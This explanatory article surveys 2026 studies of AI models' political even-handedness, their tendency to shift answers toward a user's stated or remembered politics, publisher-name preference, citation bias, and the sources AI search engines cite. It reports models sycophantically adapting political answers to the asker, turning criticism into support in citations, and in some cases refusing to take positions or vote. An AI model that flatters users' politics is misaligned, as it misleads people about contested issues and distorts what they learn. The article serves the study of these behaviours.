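Newer Claude models score slightly higher. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also said that three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, were helping it review how its models handle political conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the model's results on bias and integrity as comparable to those of Opus 4.8.

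By October, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had all reached 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result in Anthropic's posts, so the rise from 95% could reflect better models or a different test. Now that almost every pair passes, the test is also less useful for comparing models.

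The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, wrote its own 36 prompt pairs and used graders from outside Anthropic. Qwen3.8-27B rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each even-handed on 35. With so few pairs, the true rates could be anywhere from 82% to 100%, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the 99%. Repeating single prompts was more revealing, as GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of a request for an email to a neighbour 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once.

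Other outside tests have found much more bias. Wulfsohn (2026) reports in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* that ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time in a Washington Post study, and that Claude and Grok also leaned left to some degree.

The design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

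Like the word association test, Convovo's prompt turns even a slight preference into a definite choice. A commenter in the online discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that forced answers reveal a model's latent tendencies, whereas users are affected by how well the model compensates for those tendencies in realistic conversations. This is probably right for most users, since only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in Anthropic's October sample asked whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters often have little other information and a model's preference could matter more.

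## Political answers that change with the person asking

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests vary the slant of the question but not the information given about the person asking it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the same political questions and changed only an opening sentence in which the asker stated an identity. All six leaned left when the asker gave no identity. When the asker identified as a conservative Republican, the models answered most of the partisan survey questions more like Republicans than like Democrats.

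### One sentence about the asker

The questions came from three questionnaires: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of the US public. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave 30,990 responses in April 2026.

Pew had recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered the 1,540 survey questions, so Törnberg and Schimmel could measure which party's supporters each model resembled. They used Wasserstein distance, the amount of shifting it takes to turn one set of answers into another. For example, a question might offer three options: raise spending, keep it or cut it. Among Democrats, 60% say "raise" and 40% "keep". Among Republicans, 10% say "raise", 20% "keep" and 70% "cut". If the model's answer is "raise", 40% of Democrats are one step away from it, so the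 distance is 0.4. For Republicans, 20% are one step away and 70% are two, so the distance is 1.6 and the model is closer to the Democrats.

The table covers the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most. The ranges run from the lowest model to the highest.

| What the asker said | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
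| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

The Republican sentence cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel also scored the models on the Political Compass Test, from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The Republican sentence moved GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47, and only GPT-4o stayed left of centre.

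### An inferred auditor or a real lean?

Törnberg and Schimmel think the default prompt is not neutral, because a bare multiple-choice question looks like part of a study. The model then responds as though a researcher were asking and gives the answer a researcher would probably like. This would be sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. If a model already answers as though the user were progressive, adding a sentence that says the user is progressive will change little.

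Two follow-up tests support this account. When the models were asked to describe the person behind a question, 94% of their descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. In the second test, the models guessed which answer the asker wanted to hear to each of the 30 most partisan questions. They picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker gave no identity, 87% when the asker was the progressive and 19% when the asker was the conservative.

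The rival explanation is that the models lean left by default, adapt to anyone who states a party, and have little room to move further left. A model that starts at 74% can rise by at most 26 points but can fall by 74. If the progressive sentence moves it to 89% and the conservative one to 29%, which are typical values for this experiment, it has moved 58% of the way to the upper limit and 61% of the way to the lower one. Measured this way, the two effects are about equally strong.

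Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one on their distance measure. The ceiling affects this figure too, because in the spending example a model that says "raise" is already as close to Democrats as a single answer can be. The ratio is also unreliable because the leftward shift was so small that it averaged about zero once they had run the questions three more times.

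Törnberg and Schimmel's strongest statistical argument is that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker (r = 0.80). But if a strong cue moves every model to roughly the same position, the models that start further away will move further, whatever caused their starting position. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that such a ceiling effect would produce the same correlation. The correlation is also based on only six models.

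Askers without a stated party provide a better test. If the default lean were mainly a response to an imagined academic, it should weaken when the asker is "a retiree filling in a survey I got in the mail". On the 30 most partisan questions, the retiree moved answers to the right by 0.03 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. A student doing civics homework made almost no difference. The models also rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle, so trying to please that asker is unlikely to explain a left lean. The 75% result may arise because a model with no information about the asker predicts that the person wants the answer it would have given anyway.

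The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that models adapt to a stated identity, but only weak evidence that an imagined auditor explains the default lean. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt. They advise testers to vary the asker and report how much the score changes, which is good advice whether or not an imagined auditor explains the lean.

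### How people reveal their politics

A model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer in character, and Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this probably accounts for some of the effect. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested political labels and stated opinions separately, without asking for role-play. Given only a label, all 13 models shifted towards the politics it implied. The models that responded most to labels were not the ones that responded most to opinions, so a test that uses only one signal can miss a model's sensitivity to the other.

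Most users announce neither. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted 7,500 conversations in which a user let a political view slip during small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- GPT-5.5 moved towards every user's view.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.
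- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for strongly conservative users 35% of the time and for almost nobody else, though it did not adopt their view.
- Gemma 4 declined to take a position for anyone.

All six systems agreed with each user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so even those that held back on abortion could adapt their answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position for every user. Timoneda infers that developers choose the topics on which their systems accommodate users, although nobody outside the companies can see which part of the training or instructions is responsible.

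Timoneda also explains why an average score can hide this pattern. A system that gives liberals pro-choice answers and conservatives pro-life ones can have the same average position as one that refuses to answer anyone. An auditor who reports only the average would call both balanced.

### The same models on Swiss referendums

The default lean also depends on what the tester asks. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models two sets of Swiss questions. The first was Smartvote, an online questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. In the second, the models read the government's short official summary of each of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, then voted yes or no.

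On Smartvote, 66 models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the right-wing SVP, much as earlier studies would predict. Barmettler put the referendums to nine leading models but could not use the votes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused to vote on almost all of them in the main version. Most of the other eight agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. Their average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 points higher than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

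Barmettler's preferred explanation is caution. Left-wing parties tend to back proposals for change, so a model that rejects most proposals will end up voting with the centre even if its political leaning hasn't changed. This explanation fits two of the models well. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large on 40, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six voted yes about half the time, so general caution can't fully explain their votes.

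Smartvote questions and referendums do not divide as cleanly into abstract and concrete as Barmettler describes, since one Smartvote question is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The two sets also cover different proposals. Some models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote in 98% of the referendums, and if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that repeats the results will look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes.

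Despite these doubts, the study gives reason not to treat a questionnaire score as a forecast of how a model will behave on other tasks. The eight models' positions on Smartvote did not predict which side they took in the referendums. An organisation that wants to know how a model will summarise a bill should test it on that task.

### 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts

Every experiment so far used invented users. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterm elections, a browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a user's earlier conversations, so ChatGPT may have a good deal of information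 about a person who has never mentioned a party in the current chat.

The questions resembled ones a voter might ask, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" or whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated the four answers together, in random order, from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers did not tell these judges which answers had used memory, but a mention of the user's job or family could still reveal this.

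Asking twice in each setting lets the researchers measure the noise floor, the chance variation between ChatGPT's answers to the same question, and subtract it:

memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting

Suppose the two answers with memory score +1 and 0, and the two without it both score −1. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. The gaps between the two answers within each setting are 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. The memory effect for this question is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point. An auditor who asked only once in each setting might see a gap of 2 and attribute all of it to memory.

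The published method is slightly ambiguous about the noise floor. The audit's diagram describes it as the gap between answers in the same setting, but the summary mentions only the pair without memory. In the example, using that pair alone would give a floor of 0 and an effect of 1.5. The choice matters if memory makes answers more variable as well as more slanted.

Across all questions, the gap between settings exceeded the noise floor by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. That average could arise if one answer in ten moved by a full point and the rest didn't move. The effect was largest for questions about news.

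The gap doesn't show which way answers moved, so the researchers separately measured whether memory moved them towards the user's own party. On average, it moved them by 0.10 standard deviations, towards the Democratic side for Democrats and the Republican side for Republicans. The statistical evidence for this shift is weaker than for the gap.

Individual answers could change much more. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs got a voting answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with it on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations. Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation, both with memory on.

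Memory made no substantial difference to tone or to the sources cited, so the researchers conclude by elimination that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. This is plausible, because an answer can favour a candidate just by giving more space to an issue on which that candidate is strong, but a count of which issues and facts appeared would be firmer evidence. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the audit quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026).

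The researchers call these results preliminary and expect the numbers to change as they refine the method. The memory-off answers used for comparison may also be personalised, since ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and approximate location. If so, the audit understates the total effect of personalisation.

### Large effects in questionnaires, small ones in accounts

A fall of 62 percentage points and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations can't be compared directly, but the first effect is clearly much larger. Much of the difference probably comes from the strength of the cue. Törnberg and Schimmel put a party label directly before the question. A real account might contain little about politics, and people whose memories contain nothing political pull the average towards zero. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. A one-line memory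 calling the user a Republican shifted models' citations towards the political right, while memories that gave only an occupation typical of one party had no significant effect.

The form of the answer also matters because a forced choice magnifies a slight leaning, as it does in the word association test. In a 400-word answer about tariffs, a slight change in leaning might only add a sentence about factory jobs and remove one about prices. Törnberg and Schimmel's headline figures also come from the 500 questions that divide Americans most, and they asked for the model's "view". Several of the Princeton questions were about what had happened or where candidates stood, which leaves less room for opinion.

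The studies also used different models, and the questionnaire experiment left out ChatGPT's standing instructions. Nobody has varied all these factors in one experiment, so their separate effects are unknown. But Timoneda's abortion results suggest that even in a natural conversation, answers can change with the person asking once the user presses for a direct answer.

### Staff with personalised accounts

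Suppose two policy officers at a housing charity each ask ChatGPT for a background note on a proposed rent cap. One has used it for months to draft tenants' campaign leaflets, and the other uses it to help a relative who lets out flats. If memory has the effect that the Princeton audit found, their notes may stress slightly different things, and each officer would find the slant hard to notice because it leans towards what they already think. The charity would also struggle to reproduce either note later.

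The average effect is too small for most organisations to measure. If the difference between paired answers varied by about one standard deviation, detecting a shift of 0.10 would take nearly 800 pairs. It is much easier to switch memory off for shared work, or to use an organisational account with fixed instructions and no personal history, provided that someone checks those instructions. Prompt templates should leave out the writer's politics and role unless the task needs them, since an opening like "As a tenants' campaigner" is closer to the strong cue in the questionnaire experiment than to the weak one in the field.

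An organisation can still test for larger effects with a swap test that changes only the description of the user. It would send its usual questions with a line identifying the user as a campaigner, then with one identifying them as a landlord, and then with an irrelevant line. Hagar used "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." Sending each version at least twice shows how much the answers vary by chance. Answers from an account without memory still reflect the model's default lean, so consistent notes may all be slanted the same way.

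## Choosing articles and papers by the name of their source

A swap test can change the named publisher of an article, just as it can change the gender of a person. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models from six developers matching texts under different publishers' names. Most of the larger models consistently favoured some names over others. This tendency, called source preference, matters because a model searching for information discards most of what it finds, and the user rarely sees what it left out.

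### How pairwise choices become a ranking

For the news test, ChatGPT wrote 25 pairs of articles, each pair on the same topic, such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. The model under test played an editor, saw both articles with a publisher's name on each, and chose the one that better met journalistic standards. The names came from 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right of the US media. For research papers, ChatGPT paraphrased the same title and abstract twice, and each version carried a different journal's name. For shopping, the product and price stayed the same and only the shop changed.

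Every source met every other source equally often, so a simple percentage is enough to rank them:

preference percentage = 100 × comparisons won / comparisons entered

Suppose a model compares each pair of three outlets 20 times. It chooses A over B 16 times, A over C 18 times, and B over C 12 times. A wins 34 of its 40 comparisons (85%), B wins 16 (40%) and C wins 10 (25%). If the names made no difference, each outlet would win close to 50%.

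### What models say and what they choose

Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was better, without showing them any article or product. The table gives the standard deviation of the preference percentages, which measures how much they varied between sources. It is 0 if all sources win equally often, and about 29 if the model ranks 60 sources in a strict order.

| Model | News, asked directly | News, choosing articles | Shops, asked directly | Shops, choosing products |
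|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

When asked directly, most of these models ranked the news outlets in an almost strict order, but the outlets' names had less influence on their choices between articles. Ministral-8B stated strong preferences among shops, yet the shop's name had almost no effect when it chose between products. A low score doesn't prove that a model based its choices on the content, since Llama-3.2-1B would score exactly 0 on shops if it always picked the first product.

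A model can also rank sources differently when asked about them than when using them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases, using 13 open models and invented sources. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its actual preference but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. As with political questionnaires, a test of source preferences has to resemble the real task.

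### Three articles on each of 3,855 events

Matched texts are artificial, so Khan and colleagues repeated the test with real news from AllSides, a website that sets a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about the same event side by side. They collected complete sets for 3,855 events. For each event, the model picked the article it would publish, and the researchers shuffled the articles to balance the effect of order. They ran the experiment under six conditions:

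| Condition | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Source hidden | Titles and texts only |
| Source shown | Titles, texts and the true publishers |
| Do not be biased | The same, with an instruction to ignore preconceptions about publishers |
| Left–right swap | The left and right articles with each other's publisher |
| Centre–right swap | The centre and right articles with each other's publisher |
| Left–centre swap | The left and centre articles with each other's publisher |

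Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than left-leaning or centrist ones, and showing the publishers' names widened the gap. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models chose it more often. The smallest models chose all three kinds about equally often, whatever the labels. Telling models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" made little difference, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles grew.

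An invented example shows what the swaps add. Suppose a model chooses the left outlet's article 50% of the time and the right outlet's article 20% of the time, and the centre article gets the rest. The left and right articles then exchange names:

| | Under the left outlet's name | Under the right outlet's name |
|---|---|---|
| Left outlet's article | 50% | 30% |
| Right outlet's article | 40% | 20% |

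Each article does 20 points better under the left outlet's name than under the right outlet's. Under the same name, the left outlet's article does 10 points better than the right outlet's. So 20 points of the original 30-point gap come from the publisher's name and 10 from the content. An auditor who saw only the true labels might have attributed all 30 points to the politics of the articles.

Khan and colleagues argue that some earlier findings of left-leaning news selection partly reflect this trust in particular outlets. Even if they are right, the reader still gets fewer right-leaning articles. Swapping the outlets' names may also understate the effect of those names, because a real article can reveal its publisher through its style or a phrase such as "told our reporter", and it may have been in the model's training data under its real publisher's name.

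### Journals, shops and social media handles

With research papers, the models often sensibly preferred sources that suited the subject, rather than simply picking the most famous name. Acting as specialists choosing readings for a university seminar, they chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time when the paper was about medicine, but 19% when it was about computer vision. Similarly, they chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

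Other choices are harder to defend. *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist workshop on machine translation for papers on computational linguistics. Some models also responded differently when a source's age was given as "established in" a certain year rather than as the equivalent number of "years old". They were more consistent about the h5-index, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited, and favoured higher values.

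A model's preference for a source also depends on how the source is named. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of its X page. A rate of 50% means no preference. Khan and colleagues warn that this reliance on the form of a name could help an impostor whose handle resembles a trusted name.

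### When is trusting a publisher sound judgement?

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable. When the texts are matched, the model needs some tie-breaker, and the publisher's reputation is a reasonable one. The publisher's name is more useful when two sources disagree and the model can't check the facts.

Suppose two newspapers give different figures for evictions in a city. One gets such figures right 95% of the time and the other 80%, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right this time. The chance that it is the more reliable paper is:

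(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83%

A model that ignored the names would be guessing.

Schuster and colleagues created this kind of conflict with invented people, buildings and events, so that no model could have learned the details in training. Most of the 13 models preferred information from government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. That order is a sensible default for a date of birth in a civil registry but a poor one for a government's account of its own conduct, as the Chinese state media articles illustrate.

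Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the models' order of preference, although repetition adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2% with further training, while preserving at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

Trust in a source's name becomes bias when the name outweighs something the model could have checked on the page. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for this bias in live web searches. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers worked out which websites each model favoured, then compared pairs of results where one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other. For example, if a user wanted a hotel with parking and a pool, one result might mention both and the other only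 the pool.

If the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the models chose the worse one in 68% of the cases where they chose exactly one of the two. With the sites the other way round, the figure was 2%. It was 19% when the model had no clear preference between the sites. (All three are medians across models and types of search.)

Those figures probably overstate the effect of the name itself. Song and colleagues identified the favoured sites from the same searches, so a site could be labelled "favoured" and chosen more often because its listings were clearer. Their swap test avoids this problem by exchanging only the sources and keeping each title and text the same. The table shows how many percentage points more often some of the models chose an item when it carried a favoured source's name.

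| Model | Products | Hotels | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

All of these except Gemini's hotel figure are statistically significant. They also help with a weakness of the earlier study, in which Khan and colleagues tested only smaller models, namely ten open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1. Larger models in that study tended to have stronger preferences, and Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones. These findings give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

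### How well models judge outlets

Even a sensible rule about reputation fails if the model misjudges the reputations. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news websites from the web address alone. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first, as with the graders of political balance.

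Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Larger models more often answered that they didn't know a site. All the models favoured liberal outlets by default. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards outlets on that side.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026), a smaller study, found closer agreement with experts when three open models rated 47 American and German outlets. The ratings of the American outlets were closest to the views of the centre-left public. These outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, which makes them easier to rate. One model also occasionally named the rating websites AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check in its reasons, so it may have been recalling published ratings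 instead of judging the outlets.

### Where the preferences might come from

Khan and colleagues tested whether models learn to trust a publisher by seeing its name near words of praise. They counted the documents in ten large training collections that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the models' rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

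This rules out only a crude explanation, because a page that accuses an outlet of lacking journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it. The researchers also had to rely on public collections.

Song and colleagues showed one way a preference can form. They invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 examples of choosing the better of two products. In one version, the better product carried the name of one shop in the pair 80% of the time. After training, when the two products were equally good, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% before. The models were never rewarded for choosing a shop, but they had learned to use the name as a shortcut to the better product and kept using it when it no longer helped. It is unknown whether commercial models acquired their preferences this way.

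### Instructions, missing facts and hidden names

A general instruction to ignore the source seems to have very little effect. When Song and colleagues told five models that a web address had no relation to a product's price, the favoured shop's share of choices changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

A concrete criterion worked better in a shopping task where models chose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to choose by price, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When they told it to choose by delivery speed, it picked the fastest 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. But most Amazon sellers are obscure, so the model had little brand preference to overcome. An instruction such as "prefer the article that links to the court ruling" might help with news, but Khan and colleagues didn't test one.

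Song and colleagues also tried telling the models that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap, which cut the favoured shop's share by 7 to 23 points, depending on the model. This remedy is awkward because it counters one assumption with another that may be false, and the user has to know in advance which shop the model favours. Supplying the missing facts is better where they are available. Some models' stated reason for choosing a favoured shop was that it usually had low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the favoured shop's share by 3 to 28 points.

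The most direct remedy is to hide the source while the model chooses. In the live searches, hiding names and web addresses lowered the preference score of favoured sites by an average of 5.8 percentage points and raised that of disfavoured sites by 5.9. Some preference remained, perhaps because writing and presentation also differ between sites. Nearly all of the improvement came from hiding the address, so a tool that deletes "Walmart" from the text but leaves walmart.com above it will change little.

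When the names of sources are hidden, a model can't tell a court's own summary from an anonymous post about the case, or notice that a landlords' association paid for a study of rent caps. It may then choose a well-written article from an unreliable site over a clumsy one from a careful local paper. A housing charity could hide the names while the model shortlists articles for relevance and evidence, then reveal them so that a member of staff can check reliability and conflicts of interest. Comparing the model's shortlist with one made with the names visible would show which articles it had chosen or rejected because of their publisher.

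### References from memory

Hiding names is impossible when a model suggests references from memory, because it has no list of candidates to choose from. It may then favour papers that are already famous, a pattern researchers call the Matthew effect, in which highly cited papers attract more citations.

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest replacements. The real works GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

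Much of the same team ran a larger study across many more fields, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o the details and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had. Only about 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, about 90% were among the most cited 10% for their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

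Memory could explain part of this. A model can reproduce the title of a famous paper more accurately than that of an obscure one, so the suggested papers that really exist will tend to be famous. To test this, the researchers compared those papers with an equal number of the most cited references in each original paper, and the gap remained. A landmark paper is often the right one to cite, however, and neither study shows that the model preferred a paper because of its fame or its journal, which would take a swap test.

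By autumn 2026 the pattern had appeared in newer models too. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid sentences containing citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write replacements with references. The papers the models chose had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human writers chose. The gap was much smaller for critical citations, for which two of the models chose less-cited work than people did.

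The models also used a smaller share of their citations to criticise or contrast with earlier work, 11% to 17% compared with 19% for people. Depending on the model, 12.5% to 31.1% of the sentences that people had written as criticism became support. Live web search barely changed this for GPT-5.1. A reader of such a literature review would see less disagreement than the field contains, even if every reference were real.

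The models were less biased than people in one respect. Human writers cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited the writers or their collaborators in less than 2%. A model may therefore help a researcher find work by people they don't know, as long as someone also searches a database for recent and critical papers.

Supplying a list of candidates does not by itself remove bias. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) tested how models select references from such lists and found a bias related to the gender of the papers' authors, which simple instructions reduced only slightly. Song and colleagues found that the source's name affected models' choices even though the models also had the papers' titles and summaries.

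## Sources cited by AI search engines

An AI search engine, such as ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity or Google's AI Mode, searches the web to answer a question and links to its sources. It writes a search query, receives results, reads pages and chooses what to cite. Swap tests show that a publisher's name can sway the model's choice among the articles it receives, but the list of sources can also become lopsided before that choice.

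### One question about 35 Senate races

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) followed these stages during the US midterm elections. On each of the 18 days before the vote, they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five a day from each model for each race.

The models already differed at the first stage, when they wrote their searches. This affects their answers because a model that searches only for polls is unlikely to find a candidate's housing plan. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini searched mainly for positions and rarely for polls, while Grok searched for nearly everything, including how to vote.

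A search system then returns a list of pages. The list depends on which pages the system's crawler (the program that collects them) could reach and how the system ranks them. AI search engines use different search systems. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, report that Gemini depends on Google and that Grok, by its own account, uses no outside provider. They think ChatGPT relies on Bing.

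At the third stage, the model opens only some of the pages. It may get only the first lines of an article behind a paywall, and a cluttered page can be hard for software to read. Zhang and colleagues compared samples of 10,000 links and found that the pages AI engines cited had simpler text than the pages in ordinary search results, with an average US school grade level of 14.6 compared with 18.2. The researchers saw only the final links, so they can't tell whether the models were more likely to cite simpler pages or just received more of them.

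Finally, the model picks the few pages it will show the reader. In the Senate study, about a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations went to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Each model also favoured a particular news outlet, such as AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any website that averages polls.

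The models' answers may have contained the same facts despite the low overlap in sources, since many websites carry the same list of candidates. The question was also open-ended, so the answers could cover different things a voter might need to know. A narrower question, such as when the polls close in Ohio, would probably produce more overlap.

### Measuring overlap and concentration

Suppose two engines answer a question about a proposed rent cap. One cites six websites and the other five, and only one website appears in both lists. A common measure of overlap is:

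overlap = sources in both lists / different sources in the two lists combined

If one engine cites 6 websites and another cites 5, with 1 in common, they cite 6 + 5 − 1 = 10 different websites, so the overlap is 1/10, or 10%. Dividing by the length of the shorter list instead would give 20%, so a tester has to state the formula. Counting pages rather than websites usually gives a lower figure, because two engines can both cite AP but link to different AP articles.

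The tester should also ask each engine the same question twice to measure how much its sources vary by chance. If two answers from one engine share only 30% of their sources, a 10% overlap between engines is less striking.

Concentration is the share of citations that goes to a few outlets. If an engine cites news 50 times, with 20 citations to one outlet, 10 to a second, 5 to a third and one each to 15 others, the top three receive 35 of the 50, or 70%.

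Researchers often use the Gini index as well. It is 0 when every outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single outlet receives nearly all of them. The Gini index and the top outlets' share of citations can move in opposite directions. An engine that cites four outlets ten times each has a Gini index of 0, and its top four outlets hold 100% of the citations. If it also cites four small outlets once each, it draws on a wider range of outlets and the top four's share falls to 91%, but the Gini index rises to 0.41, indicating greater inequality.

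### News citations in real conversations

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, measured how concentrated citations are in AI search answers. The data came from AI Search Arena, a website where users put a question to two AI search models and choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

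| Measure of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share held by the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
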